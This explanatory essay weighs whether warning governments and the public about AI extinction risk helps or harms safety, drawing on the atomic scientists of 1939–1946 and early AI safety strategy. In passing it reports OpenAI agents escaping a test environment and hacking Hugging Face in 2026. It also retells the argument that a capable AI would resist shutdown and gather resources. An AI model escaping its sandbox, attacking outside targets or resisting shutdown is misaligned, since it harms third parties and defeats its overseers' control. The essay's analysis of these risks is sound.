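# Does Openly Warning Governments and the Public About AI Extinction Risk Help or Harm AI Safety?

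## What the dispute is about

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, usually because it escapes human control. People who take this risk seriously have disagreed for years about whom to tell. Some want to warn governments and voters plainly, arguing that people can't coordinate against a danger most of them have never heard of. Others expect governments and mass politics to handle the warning badly, through incompetence, deference to industry or pursuit of military advantage, so they prefer to work quietly with the engineers and officials closest to the problem. Physicists faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb in 1939.

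The fear arises because developers have no reliable way to ensure that a very capable AI system pursues the goals they intended. The Standard's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* retells the usual illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all matter, including humans, into paperclips or the means of making more. The same problem would arise with almost any goal, because a system cannot finish its task if it is switched off and can usually do more of it with more resources. A capable enough system would therefore tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, even without malice. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems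 with little human help, perhaps faster than people can supervise.

People still disagree about how likely any of this is. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Such figures are personal judgements, and there are no past cases to base them on. The heads of two leading laboratories now voice the concern too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the United Nations Security Council that the danger was real. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

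### Audience, candour and channel

Anyone who believes the risk is real and wants to act on it has to choose an audience (officials, legislators or the public), a level of candour (naming extinction or discussing milder risks instead) and a channel (a private meeting or an open statement). The debate tends to group these choices into two approaches. Open engagement means telling officials, legislators or the public plainly about extinction risk and how worried the speaker really is. The insider approach means seeking influence through private advice, staff posts and modest proposals, while softening or omitting any mention of extinction.

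Going public and speaking plainly about extinction are separate decisions, and real cases often involve one without the other. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, Nate Soares describes a private dinner with an elected official. Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iran to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that the process could start in as little as three years. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that by Soares's account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, was a public proposal, but its drafters declined his advice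 to be much more explicit about extinction.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons against campaigning on job losses, deepfakes or bioterrorism when the real worry is extinction. First, he argues that listeners notice when a speaker is arguing for something secondary, and stop trusting the speaker. Second, the substitution is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to the direct version. Third, measures against deepfakes do little about superintelligence. Fourth, there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar risks to unfamiliar ones. The first two claims rest largely on his own conversations, many of which he cannot describe in full, so outsiders have trouble checking them. The third reason holds however audiences respond, and the fourth depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it.

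Part of the dispute is over tone. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames "some of the least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 for using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and for calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He writes that a backlash was inevitable. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, answered that the label "doomerism" works as a slur, and that Amodei was discouraging anyone who speaks too plainly or asks for anything too demanding. Soares concedes in the MIRI essay that arrogance and overconfidence put listeners off. The cowardice he objects to is in what people leave out, so a speaker could satisfy both Amodei and Soares on tone by stating a frightening estimate soberly. The two would still disagree about what to ask for, since Soares wants the race to superintelligence stopped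 and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable." Soares also thinks that people who expect everyone to die and then propose annual paperwork look as if they are hiding something.

### How a warning could do harm

Opponents of open engagement make at least five causal claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest.

- The warning starts a race. To explain why superintelligence is dangerous, a speaker has to explain how powerful it would be, and an official may leave the room wanting to get it before a rival does. That would worsen race dynamics, the pressure on rival firms or states to cut safety so as not to fall behind. Bostrom's term for the general problem is attention hazard: harm done by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that others would otherwise have ignored.

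- The warning invites clumsy or self-serving rules. Frightened legislators with little technical knowledge may regulate the wrong thing, or let the companies hold the pen. Regulatory capture is the name for rules or regulators coming to serve the firms that they exist to restrain. J. D. Vance, now the US vice president, made this objection in a remark that Soares quotes, saying that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents." Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's own advocacy of regulation has drawn the accusation.

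- The warning splits opinion by party. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take. While AI has low salience, voters of both parties can share a vague unease that costs no politician anything. Once salience rises, party leaders have a reason to take sides and their supporters have a reason to follow. President Trump was calling the alarm a "hoax" by September 2026, as NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* reported, though some Republicans have since joined Democrats in proposing to slow development.

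- The warning discredits the people who give it if disaster is slow to come. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Could" is not a prediction, but in 2031 few critics will dwell on the verb. The damage would probably be smaller if AI kept advancing visibly in the meantime, because the speakers would then look early and not foolish.

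- The warning hands power to states that misuse it. A government that believes AI could end the world has a reason to take control of it, and an excuse for secrecy and exceptional powers. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, makes a point that bears on this: even if researchers learned how to control a superintelligence, the institutions to stop a government or company from abusing it would still be missing. (Yoshua Bengio is one of the most prominent scientists to have called for action on AI risk.)

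Some objectors also reject the premise that extinction from AI is an urgent priority. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued for tackling the harms of existing systems first, including inequality and the loss of freedom to "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations." It also argued against alarming the public with ambiguous projections. These critics object to extinction warnings mainly because the warnings take attention away from other problems.

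### How a warning could help

The case for open engagement also comes apart into separate claims.

- The warning supplies democratic consent. People can neither accept nor refuse a gamble that nobody has described to them. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "must be shaped through democratic processes," according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Part of this claim is moral and would survive even if the warning changed nothing, since people may have a right to know what others are risking on their behalf. The causal part is that rules with public backing should last longer than rules that a few insiders arranged.

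- The warning makes restraint politically safe. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians think they can support without losing standing. A legislator may agree with a warning in private and keep quiet for fear of standing alone. Soares reports that members of Congress praised his book to him privately and that, at the time he wrote, none would endorse it in public. Open discussion could turn many private opinions into common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on.

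- The warning lets states coordinate. A government that restrains its own companies alone may simply hand the lead to a rival. Bengio told the Security Council that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone." An agreement needs governments that believe in the danger, and each has to think the others believe in it too. Hearing the warning was not enough at that meeting: the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure.

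- The warning offsets industry lobbying. AI companies have money, access and a direct stake in light regulation. The public has votes, which count against lobbying only on issues that voters care about enough to punish a politician over. Supporters of open engagement therefore want the very rise in salience that their opponents fear will bring partisanship.

Most claims on each side are compatible with most claims on the other. For example, a warning could worsen a race for five years and then make a treaty possible in the sixth. Much depends on what governments would have noticed unaided. If generals and investors would have seen the power of AI anyway, a warning adds little to the race and tells them about the danger they had missed. If they would not have, silence delayed the race. This question matters more for the earlier cases than for 2026, when Trump was already telling the General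 Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution." The two sides' claims also carry different weight depending on when someone expects superintelligence. Someone who expects it in three years has little use for a slow programme of modest bills, while someone who expects it in thirty has more reason to worry about a party split or a reputation for false alarms.

### From attention to lower risk

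A warning is meant to make the world safer through five steps: attention, stated support, binding rules, changed conduct by AI developers, and lower risk. Attention and support can exist without agreement on binding rules, as they did in the United States in late 2026. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast," and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Yet in early December, Associated Press reported, Congress had several bills and discussion drafts in circulation and no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law. Lawmakers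 also had not settled whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI.

Each link can fail for a different reason. A poll records which side people take but may not show how much they care, so a legislator can safely ignore a large majority that votes on other issues. Support for "safeguards" doesn't specify which ones, and a weak law can satisfy the demand for a strong one. Requiring companies to file reports may not affect their training of new models. Companies can also change their conduct without any law. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI held back a powerful new model, though both companies launched other models in the same month.

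Even a real change of conduct may not lower the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and that an extra year or two would be far more useful now. Many advocates of the 2023 pause would disagree. Amodei's argument illustrates why the last step, from changed conduct to lower risk, is the hardest to establish. Nobody can measure extinction risk directly, so any claim to have reduced it rests on a theory of what makes AI safer.

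The early steps are also weak evidence because both sides predict that a plain warning will attract attention. They disagree about whether that attention leads to restraint or to a race. A packed hearing or a viral post therefore cannot settle the argument. Neither can a politician's statement that AI is the most important issue of the age, since that view could lead to a crash programme as easily as to a treaty.

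### Telling the warning apart from the events

Warnings about AI come alongside other events that can also change public opinion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, public alarm has grown sharply since then. Within about ten days in September, OpenAI launched a model called Astra, more reports of misbehaving agents came out, researchers resigned in protest, and the heads of rival laboratories called for slower development. If opinion shifted that month, the timing alone would not show whether the resignations caused it.

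Testimony helps a little in judging whether warnings or events caused the alarm. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents going after targets that nobody had assigned. By his account, he was persuaded by events rather than by campaigners. He has criticised some of the campaigners, so he has an interest in saying this, but it is also quite plausible. Earlier warnings may still have affected how other people understood the events. The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so people who had never heard of AI escaping control might have taken it for an ordinary computer crime. If the alarm required both the warnings and the attack, it can't be divided into a share caused by each.

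Failures are just as hard to interpret. California's legislature weakened SB 1047 before passing it, and the governor then vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been watered down a little more. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an attempt at regulatory capture in a normal young industry and never saw that it was about extinction. He admits that the episode fits both views. The drafter later told him that strong endorsements for his book were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but cautioned that courage that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. The technology had advanced in between, and that alone can make the same message fail one year and succeed two years later.

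Better evidence has to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other events. A randomised survey can do this by showing similar people different messages in the same week. If a legislator signs a statement soon after a briefing, in a month with little other AI news, that is nearly as clear. But neither shows whether warnings change policy, because the survey only records what people tell a pollster and the signature doesn't commit the legislator to vote for anything.

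## The atomic scientists, 1939 to 1946

Both sides of the dispute over AI cite the physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb. Opponents of open engagement recall that Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939 and that the United States then built one. Supporters recall that scientists who secretly pleaded for restraint failed, while those who campaigned publicly after the war took control of atomic energy away from the army. Both accounts omit much of the history. Over seven years the scientists tried a pact of silence, a private letter to a president, secret pleas, an open campaign in Congress and a plan for international control, with very different results.

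### Keeping fission quiet

In December 1938, German chemists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a growing chain reaction, and a fast enough chain reaction would be a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. When the news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

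By mid-March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had each found that fission does release neutrons. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, so he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers back. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider pact. Journals would receive papers as usual, to record who had been first, but would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the scheme would work but went along with it.

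Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused. He believed in open science, and he worried that rivals would publish first and that his team would then lose funding for nuclear power. He also had little reason to think the pact would hold. Fermi wrote to him two days after Szilard did but did not mention secrecy, and a mistaken American press release suggested that the main result was already public. As far as the French knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

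On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, says the French paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart makes the narrower claim that the paper set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. A complete pact would probably have delayed this research without preventing it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

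Szilard had more success in 1940, when Europe was at war and he had fewer people to persuade. He withheld his own paper on reactor design. He also got Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium, though Turner didn't realise it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret. That summer another physicist, Gregory Breit, arranged without government involvement for American journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them.

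The graphite result may have mattered most. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Yet Ord points out that Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that it fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when famous names disappeared from the journals.

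This record gives some support to people who prefer to work quietly among experts. But Szilard was hiding laboratory results, and in the same months he was trying to warn a government of the danger. His example is a much better argument for keeping dangerous methods secret than for keeping quiet about the danger.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Einstein's letter, which Szilard drafted, is dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October. The letter raised the prospect of "extremely powerful bombs" made from uranium. According to the text published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), it ended by noting that the son of a senior German official had a post at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium work. Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had convened a board of civilian and military representatives to investigate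 (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939), and the physicists received $6,000.

Not much happened for the next two years. Lyman Briggs, the head of the Bureau of Standards, ran the new Uranium Committee, which rarely met. In 1944 notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, Szilard complained that officials had crippled the work from the start. By 1941 the American view was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

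The push to speed up the American programme came from Britain. Early in 1940 two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Earlier estimates had run to tons. Their secret memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Briggs received a copy and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and began persuading influential Americans himself. Bush, who Ord says had been among those holding the programme back, took fission research away from Briggs's committee and sped it up. According to Ord, the United States spent $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and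 $1.8 billion in the three years after.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, doubts that the timeline of the bomb would have changed much without the letter. Naval researchers were already looking into fission, and he suspects that some other part of the government would have formed a similar committee. He admits that this is speculative, and that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, by contrast, calls the letter "vital" because Roosevelt quickly set up the committee and development followed in 1941. Wellerstein's view is more convincing, because the committee was nearly idle for most of that time and the acceleration has a separate, well-documented cause.

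The claim that warning governments helped to produce the atomic bomb is largely right, though people usually wrongly attach it to Einstein's letter. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum, also a private warning to a government, led to the MAUD report, which led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The German scientists who wrote to their War Office in April 1939 were alerting a government too.

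The Frisch-Peierls memorandum, though, asked for a bomb. Frisch and Peierls saw no defence except the threat of retaliation, so they urged Britain "to start production as soon and as rapidly as possible". They were recommending a race, and the officials who eventually acted on their advice understood them correctly. Frisch later explained that the idea of a bomb was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. They had, but their programme never came close to a weapon, and signs of American work may have sped it up slightly. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

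### Appeals in secret

By 1944 some of the scientists were more worried about what would follow the war. Bohr wanted to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before the bomb existed, hoping to avoid an arms race. He was famous enough to make this case to Winston Churchill and Roosevelt in person that year. According to Ord, Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill dismissed the plan because he distrusted the Soviets. But in September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed in a memorandum to keep the work secret and to have Bohr's activities investigated. Soviet spies were already passing on American and British research, so Bohr's plan would have given away much less than Churchill feared.

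Bush and his colleague James Conant made a similar case from inside the government. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected other countries to catch up with America and Britain within three or four years, and thought that only international agreements could provide security after that. They had regular access to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and much of their thinking later appeared in official American policy. Secret advice was therefore not always futile, but it had no effect on how the United States used the bomb.

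On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, answered with a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the weapon first instead of dropping it on a city. The scientists predicted that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, and that an arms race was certain unless nations agreed on effective control. They argued that even if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start as long as possible to increase the American lead, in a passage reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2011).

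Stimson's advisers, including Oppenheimer, were not convinced, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision. In July Szilard organised a petition asking Truman not to attack Japan without first publishing the surrender terms and giving the Japanese a chance to accept them. Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The scientists' forecasts were good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about when Bush and Conant had expected the lead to run out. Being right was not enough, even for Bohr, who was heard by both leaders. It's less clear that secrecy was the reason. The Franck Report asked a government at war to hold back a nearly finished weapon on which it had spent almost $2 billion, and there were only weeks to persuade it. A public appeal might have failed too, and wartime secrecy rules made one practically impossible.

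Still, secrecy left the scientists with nobody to appeal to when officials said no. The government kept the Franck Report from the public until 1946 and even then censored passages, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. He traces the secrecy system partly to the self-censorship that Szilard organised in 1939 and 1940, which its founders had expected to be temporary.

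### The campaign in the open

Until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the scientists could not tell the public about the atomic bomb. On 3 October Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. It would have set up a commission with control over all atomic materials, plants and information. Military officers could have filled the commission's two most powerful posts in some circumstances, and anyone who shared atomic information without permission would have risked a heavy fine and years in prison. The House committee allowed a single day of hearings. Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, all testified for the bill, and Oppenheimer and Fermi found it acceptable.

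Many less senior scientists did not. They went to Washington from Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and other laboratories, met members of Congress and talked to the press. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that they "talked and acted as if they were the world's guilty men" and that some even discussed breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Their new federation had a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, among the groups that backed the scientists. The House committee agreed to another hearing on 18 October, at which Szilard testified, and Truman later withdrew his support for the bill.

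Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill in December, after weeks of hearings in which scientists taught senators some nuclear physics. The bill put five civilian commissioners in charge. Groves objected to the weak security provisions and the small military role, and the Senate added a committee to represent the armed services. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 and the Senate by voice vote, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

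This effort had the clearest result of any the scientists made. The president, the army and several of the country's best-known scientists backed the bill, and it would probably have passed quickly if nobody had protested. Some members of Congress had their own doubts about military control, but the protests came before Truman changed his mind, and their content matched the analysis his adviser gave him. That timing and similarity are much better evidence of influence than a packed hearing alone would be.

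The task was easier than it had been in June 1945, though. The war was over, and the destruction of two cities had already shown the danger. The men who had made the bomb had enormous prestige, and they were asking Congress to change how the country controlled a technology it would keep developing anyway. Some of their complaints were about their own working conditions. Szilard and another Manhattan Project physicist testified that the bill's penalties would keep young scientists out of the field.

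The scientists won less than they wanted on secrecy. The museum says the final Act relaxed restrictions on sharing knowledge, but President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that Wellerstein began, says late changes imposed harsh punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. The second account is more convincing because it distinguishes McMahon's first draft, which favoured openness, from the law that Congress passed.

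Civilian control may have lowered the risk of an unauthorised attack for a few years. The Act did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons, and the president could order the new Atomic Energy Commission to hand them to the armed forces. But under Truman the commission kept nearly the whole stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all the weapons, although it still needed presidential authority to use them.

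The civilian agency also built many bombs. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers its work on the hydrogen bomb, the new plants it built to expand production and a second weapons laboratory. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. An army-run agency might have built weapons faster or guarded them less carefully, but the arms race that the Franck Report predicted took place under civilian management. The campaign won binding rules and changed who ran the programme, but had little visible effect on the danger that had driven many of the scientists into politics.

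### The plan for international control

Many of the same scientists were publicly calling for international cooperation in those months, and they got official support but no international agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, endorsed a plan by a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, a public administrator. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the dangerous work, from materials to production plants. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's history site, the plan depended less on inspecting national programmes than on replacing them with an organisation that owned the facilities. No country would be allowed to have a dangerous reactor, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's reactor was peaceful.

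Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added automatic penalties for violators and insisted that no power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and he refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, and the two sides never agreed on another.

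Even before Baruch's changes, the original report already let the United States keep its bombs during the transition, while asking the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop trying to catch up. Some people blame Baruch for the failure, and his veto clause did give the Soviets an easy objection. A softer presentation might have kept talks going longer, but Soviet leaders had already expanded their bomb programme after Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. They had reason to distrust a rival that had built the bomb in secret and tried to corner the world's uranium, and Americans had reason to doubt that a closed dictatorship would tolerate inspection. Bohr's plan might have had a better chance because it came before the bomb, although Stalin could have accepted a partnership and raced anyway.

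The record does not show that public appeals work and secret ones fail. In the same year, scientists campaigned openly for both civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control. Civilian control needed votes in Congress, while international control needed the agreement of the Soviet government, over which American voters had no influence and Soviet citizens had very little.

### A danger to the enemy or to the builder

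The comparison with AI is weakest for the letter of 1939. Einstein warned Roosevelt about a German weapon, and building an American one made sense as a response. The warning about AI extinction risk is that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, including the country that won the race. An official who believes all of this has no reason to race, but one who believes only that AI will be very powerful is roughly in Roosevelt's position and may ask for what some Americans now call a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The 1939 precedent should therefore worry people whose listeners are likely to accept that AI will be powerful but ignore the danger of losing control of it. It doesn't show how a government that believed both would respond.

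The physicists did briefly face a danger of the second kind. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. If his memory was accurate, Compton was willing to lose the race to Hitler rather than accept even a small chance of extinction. He never had to choose, because further calculations soon persuaded the group that the reaction was impossible.

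Ord is glad that the scientists checked but unhappy with the conditions they worked under. Nobody outside the secret project could review the work, and the people doing it badly wanted the bomb to go ahead. In 1954, with more time and knowledge, American scientists miscalculated a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, which exploded with three times the predicted force. The project's scientists were right about ignition, and handling the danger privately did no harm. But they could settle the question with a physical calculation, and the experts who disagree about superintelligence have no equivalent.

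## Before 2023, when the warnings went to builders and donors

The physicists of 1939 had laboratory results to show officials, and by late 1945 they could point to two ruined cities. The people who began warning about AI in the 2000s had only an argument about machines that did not exist, and few of them took it to a government. Much of the early work came from Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford and from the Singularity Institute in California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed MIRI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's work as "research, education, and conferences". Its audience was mostly programmers, philosophers and wealthy people who might fund research.

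### Everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky (2008) explained this choice of audience in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited. He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some plans, such as a worldwide promise never to build dangerous AI, need everyone, so they fail if a single group refuses. He thought such plans hopeless. Other plans need a majority of voters, legislators or countries. The rest need only a few people with enough talent and money to finish a particular job.

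He thought it was possible to win majorities, but that somebody had to build a movement from nothing over many years and then defeat the factions against it. History books make this look easier than it is because they mostly leave out the movements that failed. Success also depends on luck and on how willing the public already is to listen. He told readers not to bother unless they would give their whole lives to the effort, and warned that one life would not be enough. He considered raising a hundred million dollars hard too, but much easier than changing world politics.

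This argument about cost was reasonable in 2008, when hardly any voters had heard of the danger, but it gave less reason to think that a few people could do the job at all. They would have had to design an AI that stayed safe as it became far more intelligent than its makers, and to finish before anyone built a dangerous one. If a few people with a hundred million dollars could do this, a similar group could also build an AI before working out how to make it safe. By 2022 Yudkowsky himself was writing about how to die with dignity, because he didn't expect humanity to survive.

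### When attention does the damage

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the quiet approach some of its vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. *Types of information hazards* sets out his narrower categories, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already available to everyone, because someone looking for a way to do harm has many options and a warning can draw their attention to one.

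The standard example is a memo that circulated among al-Qaeda's leaders in 1999. Its author remarked that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Western experts had been saying this to try to get their own governments to prepare.

The example is real but only partly fits AI. The memo's author wanted to kill people and was looking for a means, so a more frightening warning was more useful to him. Few executives or ministers want to kill everyone. Szilard's secrecy campaign is not a close match either, because it mainly concerned data hazards.

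Still, people in AI safety worked quietly because they thought public or political interest might set off a race to superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article says this left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have since filled.

### Staying on good terms with the companies

By 2022, friendship with the AI companies was another justification for the quiet approach. That August, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He imagined Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties, and wrote that AI really was like that. People working on capabilities (making AI more powerful) and people working on safety were often colleagues, and two of the biggest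 safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

Alexander thought a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies susceptible to shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their staff became demoralized and quit, the lead would pass to firms just behind them, such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. Heavy American regulation could also slow those firms, but it wouldn't bind China. So he asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a thirty-year delay might change the answer by giving researchers time to solve the safety problem.

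Public warnings also risked alienating AI companies and researchers. The companies paid for safety research and gave safety researchers access to their newest models. Most AI researchers outside the companies were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work, but they might have come to see its advocates as hostile to their field.

Alexander saw some use for government, noting that Europe's rules on genetically modified crops and America's on nuclear power had more or less stopped those industries. He even considered letting three large companies help write rules under which only they could do the research, slowly and carefully. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. Many opponents of open engagement fear this kind of regulatory capture, yet Alexander, who defended the quiet approach, offered it as a possible solution. When he asked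 specialists in AI policy what the plan was, some told him it might be a secret.

Others distrusted government much more. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not. In an online discussion, one reader who liked much of the letter said they had refused to sign it because they expected governments to step in clumsily and corruptly and make everything worse. The reader thought that technology leaders often had better judgement than elected politicians and that people could at least argue with them, whereas in a bureaucracy often nobody had the power to do anything differently. The reader cited the handling of Covid, and added that almost nobody in government understood AI systems or the case for extinction risk. When someone replied that a few important American officials had taken a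 course on it, the reader conceded that some people in think tanks understood, but still suspected that no elected official did.

The complaint about bureaucracies is serious, and better briefings would not solve the problem. The complaint about officials' ignorance is weaker. They were ignorant partly because the people who understood the argument had chosen not to explain it to them.

### The companies that the warnings helped to start

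Yudkowsky's institute had hoped to interest a few talented people with access to money, and it succeeded. Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was about superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which put extinction risk on the *New York Times* bestseller list and, as Transformer notes, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Two years later Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the effective altruism movement, gave OpenAI $30 million. (Effective altruists try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and many of them put AI near the top of the list.)

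In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic, which presented itself as even more concerned with safety than OpenAI. It raised $580 million the next year. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of that came from effective altruists and rationalists, the online community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing.

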